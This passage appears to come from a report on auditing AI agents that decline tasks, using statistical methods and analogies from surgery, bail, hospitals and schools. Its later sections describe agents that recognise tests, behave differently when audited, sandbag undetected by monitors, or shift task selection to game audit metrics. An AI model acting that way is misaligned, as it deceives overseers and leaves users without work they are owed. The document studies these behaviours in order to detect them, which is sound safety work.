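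An auditor might also ask the agent to forecast its chance of success before it decides, and check whether acceptance within a band rises with the forecast. Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted. The forecast should be about the specific request, since *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a general type of task were unreliable, while their answers on individual cases were more useful for deciding when to abstain. But an agent with an incentive to look good in the audit could report the same confidence for every request.

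Training can improve self-prediction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent rewarded when its stated confidence matched the outcome. It learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, without lowering its success rate. The result held in two text-based simulated environments and was inconclusive in a third. An agent with this ability could hand off hopeless tasks before wasting anyone's time, but it could also skim off the easy tasks more effectively.

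### How strong hidden difficulty would have to be

An auditor who can't measure hidden difficulty can still calculate how much of it would be needed to explain a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose the reference group's average success rate in a band is *p*. Half the tasks have a success rate of *p* + *d*, the other half have a rate of *p* − *d*, and the agent takes a share *s* of its accepted tasks from the better half. An agent of ordinary ability would then have

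O/E = 1 + *d*(2*s* − 1) ÷ *p*

For Agent C's hard tasks, *p* is 40% and O/E is 1.5. Several combinations would produce that ratio without any extra skill.

| Share of accepted tasks from the better half | Success rates needed in the two halves |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% and 20% |
| 90% | 65% and 15% |
| 75% | 80% and 0% |
| Less than 75% | Impossible |

If Agent C's successes were partly luck, less hidden difficulty is needed to explain them. It succeeded on 48 of the 80 tasks it accepted, so its true success rate on those tasks could plausibly be as low as 49%. If it took only the easier half of the tasks, success rates of 49% on that half and 31% on the other would then be enough. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation using the lower end of the plausible range for the success rate.

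The acceptance rate also limits how much selection can raise O/E, however difficulty varies within the band. The reference group would succeed on 160 of the 400 hard requests, so an agent of the same ability couldn't expect more than 160 successes even if it picked its tasks perfectly. If it accepts 80% of the band, its expected number is 128, so selection can't raise its O/E above 160 ÷ 128 = 1.25. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the acceptance rate. An O/E of 1.5 from an agent that accepts 80% of hard requests must therefore reflect skill, luck or a mistake in the expected rate. Agent C accepts only 20%, so its limit is 5, which is too high to rule out selection. Surgical records don't allow this calculation because they don't count the patients whom surgeons refused.

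The auditor then has to judge whether hidden difficulty could plausibly be large enough to explain the agent's ratio. One way is to remove a known feature from the ratings, such as whether a request includes screenshots, and recalculate. If Agent C's ratio on hard tasks rises from 1.5 to 1.6, adjusting for screenshots had lowered it by 0.1. Hidden difficulty would need about five times that effect to bring the ratio from 1.5 down to 1. That would be surprising if screenshots were the strongest recorded predictor, but not if the ratings used only a few weak ones. In Medicare, the formula explained 11% of the variation in costs, while insurers can probably predict at least 20% to 25%, so the information missing from the formula was about as useful for prediction as the information in it.

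A panel can also measure how much difficulty varies within a band. Suppose it attempts each request in a random sample of hard requests ten times. If every request had a 40% chance of success, the number of successes per request would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. With Agent C's two kinds of request, it would be about 2.4. A standard deviation near 1.5 would make an explanation like Agent C's unlikely, unless the difficulty affects only the audited agent. If a plausible amount of hidden difficulty would explain the audit's result, the auditor needs to see how the agent performs on requests it would have declined.

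## Finding out how declined tasks would have gone

A complete log shows which tasks an agent declined, but not whether it would have completed them. Bail records have the same gap, because a court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared judges with an algorithm, because the data showed new crimes only among released defendants.

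Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 8 of the 80 miss their court date. That 10% rate probably doesn't apply to the 20 in jail, since the judge presumably had reasons for keeping them there. Some of those reasons, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom, may not appear in any file. An algorithm that learns from the 80 could rate some of the 20 as safe to release because their files look similar.

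Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data from the decision process it would improve. Auditing an agent adds a further complication, because the agent being audited made the decisions that hide the outcomes.

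Reweighting the accepted tasks to resemble the declined ones may not show how the declined ones would have gone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even if the records contain everything relevant. For example, if an agent declines every request that includes a scanned form, no accepted request can stand in for those. The paper proposes using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. An auditor can't safely do the same with an agent's consistent declines, because treating them as correct would assume the answer to the audit's question.

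### Limits that need no assumptions

An auditor who doesn't know how the declined tasks would have gone can still calculate the lowest and highest success rates an agent could have had on all its requests. Agent B received 1,000 requests, declined 350 and succeeded on 545. Its success rate on all 1,000 would have been 54.5% if it had failed every declined task and 89.5% if it had completed every one.

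| | Requests | Successes | Declined | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 513 | 30 | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Hard | 400 | 32 | 320 | 8% | 88% |
| All | 1,000 | 545 | 350 | 54.5% | 89.5% |

The distance between the two limits always equals the share of requests that the agent declined, so a longer log of the same kind doesn't narrow it. Agent A attempted everything, and its known rate of 70% lies inside Agent B's range, so we can't tell from the limits which agent is better. Agent B's rate is much more uncertain on hard requests, where the limits are 80 points apart, than on easy ones, where they are 5 points apart.

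The range narrows if we assume that Agent B would succeed no more often on the tasks it declined than on the tasks it accepted in the same band. Its success rate then can't exceed 90% on easy requests or 40% on hard ones, and the upper limit for all requests falls from 89.5% to 70%. The assumption is plausible for an agent that declines tasks it expects to fail. It could be wrong for an agent that declines long but simple jobs, so the auditor should publish the range with and without it. To narrow the range further, someone has to attempt some of the declined tasks.

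### Compulsory assignment

Compulsory assignment means making the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it declines. The agent first decides as usual, and the log records its decision. The surrounding software then randomly samples the declined tasks in each difficulty band and sends them back with an instruction to attempt them. The remaining declined tasks are handled as usual. Whoever judges the results shouldn't know which tasks the agent had declined, and the auditor should fix the sample size in advance.

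One hundred attempts would cost up to $100 at the coding prices given earlier, or about $7,700 at the highest price Rana and Ivanov reported for office work through a browser. Some users would also have to wait for an attempt that fails.

The main weakness is that an agent can comply without trying. If it quits after three steps, the declined tasks will look harder than they are. To detect this, the auditor can compare the effort spent on assigned tasks that failed with the effort on accepted tasks that failed in the same band. An agent may also learn that declining sometimes leads to an order to do the work anyway, and start declining less. To avoid this, the operator can remove the option to decline from a random tenth of all requests. The auditor then compares the agent's success rate on those requests with its rate on the tasks it chose.

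### The test on Agent C

Agent C, which picks the more promising requests within the hard band, succeeded on 48 (60%) of the 80 hard tasks it accepted. Suppose the auditor makes the agent attempt 100 of the 320 hard tasks it declined, and it succeeds on 35.

The standard error of the 25-point gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 80 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.073

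or 7.3 percentage points. The gap is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Assigning more tasks helps only up to a point, because the auditor still has just 80 accepted tasks to compare them with.

| Declined hard tasks assigned | Standard error of the gap | Size of a 25-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.0 points | 2.3 standard errors |
| 100 | 7.3 points | 3.4 standard errors |
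| All 320 | 6.1 points | 4.1 standard errors |

The auditor can now estimate Agent C's success rate on all hard requests. Agent C accepted a fifth of them and succeeded on 60% of those, and it would succeed on about 35% of the rest, which gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%. This matches the reference group's rate, so Agent C no longer appears better than the group at hard requests. The trial narrows the range for Agent C's rate from 12–92% to roughly 33–47%.

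This works only if the auditor compares accepted and declined tasks within the same band. Pooling all 350 declined tasks would nearly hide the problem. Agent C would succeed on 39.7% of them (27 of the 30 easy tasks and 112 of the 320 hard ones), while the ratings predict 44.3%. In a random sample of 100 tasks from the pool, the 4.6-point shortfall would be smaller than one standard error.

The shortfall is small because Agent C declined most of the hard band. Its success rate is 20 points above the reference group's on the 80 hard tasks it accepted and 5 points below on the 320 it declined, so the gaps balance out (80 × 20 = 320 × 5). Comparing the declined tasks with their expected rate therefore shows a difference of at most 5 points, while comparing them with the accepted tasks in the same band shows 25. Pooling all 650 accepted tasks would also weaken the result, because 570 of them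 are easy tasks on which Agent C performs as predicted.

The same trial would detect an agent that the acceptance test misses. The agent in the earlier example accepts half the requests in each band, so its acceptance gap is zero, but it picks the easier of the hard tasks. It would succeed on 60% of the hard tasks it accepted and only 20% of those it declined. Agent B, which chooses at random within each band, would succeed on 40% of both. Agent B's adjusted success rate would pass this test, although the agent declines four-fifths of the hard tasks.

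A gap in success rates between accepted and declined tasks shows that the agent selects by difficulty, but the selection may be right. At the values in the earlier hand-off example, a 35% chance of success makes an attempt worth $10, while handing the task to a colleague who succeeds 80% of the time is worth $25. Agent C would be right to hand such tasks over, and the buyer's only mistake would be thinking the agent could do them. If an agent succeeds just as often on declined tasks as on accepted ones, difficulty isn't a good explanation for its declines, and the operator may be losing successes for no reason.

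### Random routing among agents

Random routing assigns each request to one of several agents by chance, before any of them sees it. Over many requests, each agent gets about the same mix of work, including difficulty that nobody recorded. The auditor then calculates each agent's successes per request sent to it, counting a declined task as a success if a colleague completes it.

Suppose Agents A and C each receive 1,000 requests in this way, and staff who succeed 80% of the time take over whatever an agent declines. Agent A declines nothing and succeeds at 700. Agent C declines 350 and succeeds at 561 of the rest, and staff complete 280 of the declined tasks, for a total of 841. At $15 per hand-off, the staff cost $5,250, or about $37 for each of the 141 extra successes. This comparison may be more useful to a buyer than either agent's own success rate.

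Random routing requires almost nothing extra if the operator already uses several agents, though some users will get a weaker agent than they otherwise would. But Agent C still declines the same tasks, so nobody sees how it would have done on them.

Research on bail suggests a partial remedy. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, a judge who releases 90 of every 100 defendants sees the same kinds of people as a judge who releases 80. To test an algorithm against the stricter judge, researchers take the lenient judge's 90 releases and remove the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. The comparison uses only people whom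 a judge released, so every outcome is known.

Agent A can serve as the lenient judge because it accepts every request. For each hard request that goes to Agent A, the auditor could ask Agent C whether it would have accepted, without having it do the work. Agent A would succeed on about 60% of the requests Agent C said it would accept and 35% of the others, which would reveal the hidden difficulty with little extra work. The comparison with bail is limited because whether a defendant returns to court probably depends little on which judge ordered the release, while the outcome of a task depends heavily on which agent attempts it. Agent A's results therefore show how hard the tasks are, but not how well Agent C would do on them. Agent C's hypothetical choices may also differ from its real ones.

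### Giving declined tasks to another agent or a person

The auditor can also give a reference agent or a person a random sample of declined tasks, mixed with accepted tasks from the same band. Whoever does the tasks shouldn't know which ones were declined and, as with difficulty ratings, should start from the original request.

If a panel of five agents each attempted the 80 hard tasks that Agent C accepted and 100 of those it declined, the 900 attempts would cost about $630 to $900 for coding work. A person who needed an hour for each task would take 180 hours. Where declined tasks go to human staff anyway, the operator gets the staff's results for free, as long as the log records each task through to its end. The users who submitted those tasks lose nothing either, since somebody else had to do the work.

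A clear gap in the panel's results is good evidence of hidden difficulty, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out. A panel misses difficulty that is specific to the audited agent, as in the earlier example of spreadsheets and scanned forms.

### Re-running stored requests

In an offline re-run, the audited agent attempts a stored copy of a declined request in a test environment, where its actions don't affect real customers or systems. The operator restores the code, files or account records to their state when the request arrived and uses the same model version and tools. The agent has no option to decline during the re-run.

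The auditor should also re-run some accepted tasks, because the copy may be harder or easier than the original. Suppose Agent C succeeds on 60% of accepted hard tasks in live work but 50% in re-runs, perhaps because the copy lacks a search tool. If it succeeds on 25% of the declined tasks in re-runs, the gap is 25 points when measured against the re-run rate, rather than the 35 points that the live rate would give.

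Re-runs let the agent attempt each task several times. If the copies are accurate, running the 80 accepted and 100 declined tasks five times each would reduce the standard error of Agent C's gap from 7.3 points to about 3.7. Five times as many separate tasks would reduce it further, to about 3.2, because repeating a task doesn't remove the luck in which declined tasks the auditor drew. The attempts would cost the same $630 to $900 as a panel of five, but building the copies could cost much more. A software project is usually simple to copy because its version history contains every earlier state, but a company's billing system is harder because of all its connections to banks. The results may also mislead if the agent recognizes a re-run as a test.

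### How adjusted scores have fared under random assignment

Researchers have used chance assignment to check whether the adjusted scores of hospitals and schools predict what happens to a randomly placed patient or student. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) used the assignment of emergency patients to ambulance companies. Which company picks up a patient often depends on rotation or on which crew is free, and companies differ in the hospitals they prefer. In an earlier study of New York City patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital, fire department ambulances took 64% of their patients to that hospital, while private ambulances took 29%.

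Doyle and colleagues studied 546,700 hospital stays by Medicare patients between 2008 and 2012, all for serious conditions such as strokes and broken hips. They compared patients from the same postal code whose ambulance companies usually took people to different hospitals. The table shows how outcomes changed with a large difference (two standard deviations) in hospitals' published scores.

| Difference in the hospital's score | Outcome | Ordinary comparison | Ambulance-based comparison |
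|---|---|---|---|
| Higher adjusted death rate | Death within 30 days | Up 1.1 points | Up 2.1 points |
| Higher adjusted readmission rate | Readmission within 30 days | Up 1.4 points | Up 2.7 points |
| Better record of giving recommended care | Death within a year | Down 0.4 points | Down 3.8 points |
| Better patient survey results | Death within a year | Down 0.6 points | Down 2.8 points |

Hospitals with better scores did get better results, and ordinary comparisons seem to have understated the differences between hospitals. Better hospitals may have treated patients who were sicker in ways the records missed, or worse hospitals may have recorded more illness, which would have made their adjusted results look better. But the ambulance-based estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-point effect on deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.7 points, on an average death rate of 17%.

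Ambulance assignment may not be entirely random, either. The Incidental Economist's *Good quasi-randomness is hard to find* points out that it addresses patients' choice of hospital, but hospitals might still select their patients, for instance by persuading ambulance crews to bring them wealthier people. This is plausible because nonprofit hospitals ran most of New York's private ambulances. However, Doyle and colleagues found that patients of different ambulance companies were very similar in age and recorded illness. An auditor who relies on random routing should likewise check that the vendor doesn't control the router.

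School lotteries give a more detailed test. School districts often judge a school by its value-added, which is how much better its students score than their earlier results and backgrounds would predict. Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017) examined this measure in *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, using data on about 28,000 sixth-graders at 51 Boston schools. At 28 of the schools, lotteries decided enough places for the researchers to compare applicants who won an offer with similar applicants who didn't.

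If value-added were accurate, a lottery offer that moved students to schools rated 10 points better would raise their scores by 10 points on average. In Boston, mathematics scores rose by 8.6 or 9.5 points for every 10 predicted, depending on the version of the measure. But the predictions for individual schools were wrong by more than chance could explain. Much of the close match on average came from charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run and had large effects. Without their lotteries, scores rose by only 5.5 or 6.8 points for every 10 predicted. Some of these errors might occur because schools suit some students better than others, not because the adjustment is faulty.

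An inaccurate score can still be useful. In simulations based on the Boston data, replacing the school that had the lowest value-added score with an average one raised the affected students' results by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 if the school had been chosen by its true quality. Angrist and colleagues then combined the scores with the lottery results, which increased the gain by 0.08. This also improved estimates for schools without lotteries, because they could use the lottery schools to estimate how large the errors tended to be. An auditor with trial results for only a few agents could correct the others' adjusted rates in a similar way, if the agents are broadly alike.

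Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024), in *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, adjust for each student's probability of assignment to a school. An auditor would need the same adjustment if a router sends one agent, say, 80% of billing questions but 30% of technical faults. Agents' results are comparable only among requests with the same assignment probabilities.

An adjusted score may pass or fail such a test depending on what it measures. In *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans*, Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues (2020) studied private Medicare plans using members who had to switch when their plan closed. The plans' observed death rates closely matched their real effects on survival, but existing quality ratings had no correlation with those effects. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023)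 reports a similar test based on hospital closures. An operator can run such a test whenever it retires an agent and that agent's requests pass to others. If the adjusted rates are accurate, results should improve on requests that pass to an agent with a higher rate than the retired one, and worsen on those that pass to an agent with a lower rate.

These studies support using adjusted scores as a guide to a typical provider, but they don't justify trusting one agent's score without a trial. Doyle and colleagues studied emergencies, in which hospitals have little chance to turn anyone away, and Boston's lotteries kept schools from choosing their students. An agent that can decline any task can be far more selective, so its adjusted rate could be much less accurate. Doyle and colleagues warn that hospitals may respond to scores by choosing their patients, and they recommend monitoring who gets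 access to care.

### Tasks that nobody can fairly test

Some declined tasks are too dangerous to assign. If an agent declines to delete a database because it isn't sure which one the user means, forcing it to continue could do serious damage. The operator can exclude tasks with irreversible effects, or let the agent prepare the work and have a person approve it before it takes effect. For other tasks, users should know that the operator sometimes runs such trials and should be able to ask for a person instead. The cost of ordinary failures may be modest. If each attempt costs $1 and each failure does another $10 of harm, assigning Agent C 100 hard tasks, of which it would fail 65, would cost about $750.

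Excluding tasks from testing brings back some of the original uncertainty. Suppose 120 of the 320 hard tasks that Agent C declined are too dangerous to test, and it would succeed on 35% of the other 200. Its success rate on all hard requests could then be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, before allowing for chance. The auditor should report that range instead of assuming the agent would succeed as often on the dangerous tasks as on the tested ones.

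Other tasks go out of date before they can be re-run, for example because a refund deadline has passed or a website has changed. Accepted and declined tasks can also go out of date in different ways. If the agent repaired a software fault last month, the code no longer contains it, while a fault it declined to repair may still be there. The auditor has to restore both kinds of task to their state when the request arrived, and should leave out tasks that can't be restored, using the same rule for both groups.

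The model may also change. If a new version succeeds on 50% of the tasks that the old one declined, this doesn't show that the old version could have done them. A vendor can prevent this problem by keeping the old version available until the audit ends. Otherwise, the auditor should first have the new version accept or decline the stored requests, then test it on the ones it declines.

Missing tools and context can make a declined task look impossible. If Agent C declined a request because it had no access to the customer's account, a forced attempt will fail however capable the agent is. The auditor could grant the access, but the trial would then measure how the agent performs with permissions it didn't have, so such tasks belong in a separate group. Requests that depend on a conversation are also hard to re-run, because the user is no longer there to answer questions. A person or another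 model can play the user from the stored conversation, but if the agent declined at once, there may be almost no conversation to work from.

### Why such trials are cheaper for software than for surgeons

No regulator could order surgeons to operate on a random sample of the patients they had refused. Many of those patients would be at serious risk, all of them would have to consent, and a failed operation can't be undone. Only one surgeon can perform a patient's first operation, so researchers never see how another surgeon would have done. They have to look for cases where chance affected where patients were treated, such as ambulance rotations, and they need very large samples because most patients would have gone to the same kind of hospital anyway.

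An operator can copy a software task, let several agents attempt it and discard the failures. It can also run a hundred copies of the audited agent at once, and no copy is tired by the others' work or learns from it. A small change to the router's code lets it assign tasks at random, and automated tests can check many of the results within hours. For coding tasks, the attempts in the trial of 100 declined requests that exposes Agent C cost no more than $100.

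The advantage is smaller for work that affects things outside the computer. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by phone can't repeat the call without the supplier noticing, and an order for physical goods has to be paid for. Compulsory assignment is still possible for such work, but a person bears the consequences of each failed attempt, as in surgery, though usually with much less at stake.

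## Agents that behave differently when they know they are audited

Trials help an auditor only if the agent works the same way in them as it does for customers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its behavior changes. This awareness doesn't undermine the audit if the model still works as usual, so researchers study separately whether a model can identify a test, whether it mentions the possibility unprompted, and whether it acts differently as a result.

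### How often models recognize a test

Current models can nearly always identify a conventional test when asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared standard tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each record came from a test, and other copies searched the model's written reasoning for comments about tests and grading. The last row of the table covers only alignment tests, which check for misconduct such as deception.

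| What the researchers counted | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Records that a copy of the model judged to be tests | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning that identifies an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |

The first row partly reflects how artificial the tests were, since the judging copy relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Recognition was less complete in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), where the four open-source judges had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.81 (0.5 is guessing) and leading commercial models also did well above chance. The models differed in what they treated as evidence of a test. For example, on one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 often disregarded explicit signs of testing, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated them as decisive.

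Models can recognize many more tests than they mention. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 5 before its release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes the results. Opus 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 9.8% of runs in one experiment and 2.8% in another. But when AISI asked it to tell real work records from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7.

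According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned testing in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Partly because Astra mentioned testing so often, Apollo concluded that its low rate of misbehavior in the tests was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

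### Whether recognition changes behavior

The best-known evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested comes from a study that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But both models also mentioned testing more often after the training (up from 2.3% to 4.5% of the time for o3, and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini), so some of the improvement may have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

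In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Covert behavior rose when they removed remarks about testing and fell when they added such remarks. Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the result is evidence of causation as well as correlation.

Other researchers alter a model's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the open model QwQ showed test awareness on 17.7% of one set of prompts. Steering reduced this to 0.81% or raised it to 57.9%, depending on the direction.

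Changing a model's awareness that it is being tested has varied effects on its behavior. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a Llama-based model toward awareness cut its rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness changed almost nothing, perhaps because it seldom showed such awareness without steering. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing awareness in that model modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic adds that recognizing a possible test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in real use.

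Recognizing that a setting is artificial can also make an agent behave worse. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) separates awareness of an alignment test from the belief that the surroundings are simulated. The first may make a model behave better than usual, while the second may lead it to do things it would otherwise avoid. In an audit, an agent that believes no customer is waiting might not try very hard.

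None of these experiments measured which tasks a model accepts, so applying their results to task selection is an inference. The effects range from negligible to large, so an auditor would have to measure them for the agent being audited.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, and cites a 2024 study in which models underperformed without being told to. An agent could have a reason to sandbag in an audit, because if it does well on tasks it declined, the operator may stop letting it decline them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a theoretical model of safety testing in which underperforming is the best strategy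 for a rational agent.

Developers have found little sign of sandbagging in current models. Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts of Opus 5 taking tests of dangerous capabilities, and a model flagged 18 of them for possible sandbagging or general strangeness. In 16 of the 18, Opus 5 had found a way to score more points but rejected it as cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside the company found no sandbagging.

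These searches might miss a capable model that was hiding this behavior. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, it did so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. This shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but it isn't evidence that Astra does so without being told to.

One way to catch deliberate failure comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about half of 100 two-choice questions right. A score of 30 or less would happen by luck only about once in 25,000 tests, so someone who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. It didn't work, because the models tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The method would also be hard to apply to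 software repairs, which have no fixed list of answers.

Examining a model's internals has worked better in the laboratory. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes three small models that researchers had prompted or trained to underperform. Resetting one internal signal to the value it has when the model performs honestly recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs. However, the researchers knew in advance that these models were sandbagging, and an outside auditor rarely has access to a model's internals.

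### Ordinary traffic and announced audit weeks

The main advantage of the log is that it records ordinary traffic, which contains no test for the agent to recognize. The agent made its decisions while serving real customers, before the auditor read the log. It may sometimes have suspected a test anyway, but the 5.38% and 0.018% figures for real conversations suggest that this is uncommon.

Announcing the audit period removes this advantage. Suppose Agent C, which picks the more promising hard requests, receives 100 hard requests a week. It normally accepts 20, all from the 50 on which it succeeds 60% of the time. In audit week it accepts 80, including all 50 of those and 30 on which it succeeds 20% of the time. It accepts 95% of easy requests throughout.

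| | Ordinary week | Audit week |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests accepted | 20% | 80% |
| Acceptance gap | 75 points | 15 points |
| Successes on hard tasks | 12 | 36 |
| O/E on hard tasks | 1.50 | 1.13 |

An auditor who reads only the logs from audit week will conclude that the agent seldom avoids hard work, even though it accepted only 320 of 1,300 hard requests, or 25%, over the whole quarter. A vendor could also mislead buyers by quoting the acceptance rate from audit week beside the success rate from ordinary weeks, so both figures should come from the same period.

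An agent may behave differently during an audited week without working out for itself that it is being audited. The operator might mention the audit in the agent's instructions, or the vendor might switch to a more willing version, which the log's model-version field should reveal. One line in the instructions can matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker when it takes a prompt to be a test. Stating that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and stating that it wasn't reduced the marker almost to zero. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, presumably because a deployed model can also be tested.

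### Re-runs and assigned tasks

An agent can tell more easily that it is being audited in a trial of a declined task than in ordinary traffic. An order to do a task it has just declined is an obvious sign, and in a re-run the copied files or simulated tools may look slightly wrong.

If an agent fails these tasks on purpose, its declines look justified. Agent C would succeed on 35% of the hard tasks it declined if it tried. With the values from the earlier hand-off example, attempting such a task is worth $10, while passing it to a busy colleague with a 30% chance of success is worth nothing, so the agent should have tried. If it deliberately limits its success rate to 10% in the trial, an attempt appears to lose $5, and declining looks right.

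The auditor can check this by giving the same tasks to a different agent. If that agent succeeds on 35 of 100 declined tasks and Agent C succeeds on 10, the gap is more than four times its standard error. Agent C should also re-run some tasks it accepted. If it matches the other agent on those and does worse only on the declined tasks, either it isn't trying or it is weaker at the kind of work it declines.

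Records of ordinary work may help separate the two explanations. If Agent C fails every scanned form in the trial but reads scanned forms correctly in its accepted work, a real weakness is unlikely. If it never accepts scanned forms, the auditor has only evidence about effort, such as how many steps it took before giving up. A second agent from the same developer is a poor comparison because it may share both the weakness and the habit of making less effort in tests.

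Mixing accepted and declined tasks in random order gives some further protection. An agent without memory of its earlier decisions can't look up which tasks it declined. It could still guess from their difficulty, which is presumably why it declined them.

### Agents that know all their work is scored

If an operator scores every request and the agent knows it, the agent may behave the same way in audit weeks as in ordinary ones. This can be good for customers, since an agent that accepts hard requests only because they count toward its score still does the work as long as the scoring continues.

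But the agent will then adapt to whatever the score measures. Suppose Agent C learns, from its instructions or from training on past audit results, that auditors look at the acceptance gap. It still accepts 650 tasks in total, but now accepts 65% of each band. It chooses easy requests at random and takes all 200 of the better hard requests before any of the worse ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
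| Easy requests accepted | 570 of 600 | 390 of 600 |
| Hard requests accepted | 80 of 400 | 260 of 400 |
| Acceptance gap | 75 points | 0 |
| Successes above the expected number | 16 | 28 |
| Adjusted success rate | 72% | 74% |
| Successes per request received | 56% | 48% |

Agent C no longer prefers tasks with easy labels, but it selects more strongly for tasks that are easier than their labels suggest. Brown and colleagues found a similar shift when Medicare improved its payment formula and insurers turned to people who cost less than their risk scores predicted. Agent C's adjusted rate goes up even though it completes fewer tasks.

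Compulsory assignment would still expose the agent if it tried to complete the tasks it was assigned, because it would succeed on 51% of the hard tasks it had accepted and 20% of those it had declined. Its successes per request received would also have fallen, but a buyer who saw only the acceptance gap and the adjusted rate would think the agent had improved on both.

### Countermeasures and their limits

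**Unannounced sampling.** With a complete log, the auditor can choose which period to audit after it has ended. Sampling whole weeks can miss the behavior if the agent avoids hard work only at certain times. If it does so in 5 weeks of the year, a random draw of 4 weeks has about a 66% chance of missing all of them. A sample of 500 requests spread over the year would include about 48 from those weeks. Even when sampling is unannounced, a model may learn from its training data that audits exist.

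If the operator has to announce an audit, the auditor should compare the agent's acceptance rate in that period with its rate in the weeks before and after. A seasonal change in the work could explain a small difference, so it is better to choose the announced weeks at random. The operator can also run an experiment by telling the agent, on a random half of requests, that an auditor will review the task. With 200 hard requests in each half and an acceptance rate near 20%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 points, so the experiment would clearly show Agent C's 60-point jump but not a 5-point change. If the agent already suspects that every request is under review, the notice will have little effect, and the experiment will understate how much the agent changes its behavior when audited.

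Re-running real requests removes many of the cues found in invented tests. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between two sources of an agent's suspicion that it is being tested: the task and the environment. A real request that looks like an exam question would have looked like one in live work too, so only the environment can create a difference between the re-run and the original.

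Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations and had the model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Coding work was harder to imitate because the model uses tools that depend on the state of other systems. When another model simulated the tools' responses without further help, a judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

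Newer models may be harder to convince that a task is real. In OpenAI's replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The auditor can make the same comparison, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does, and report results with and without the runs in which the agent mentioned a test. Excluding those runs won't remove the ones in which the agent recognized the test without mentioning it.

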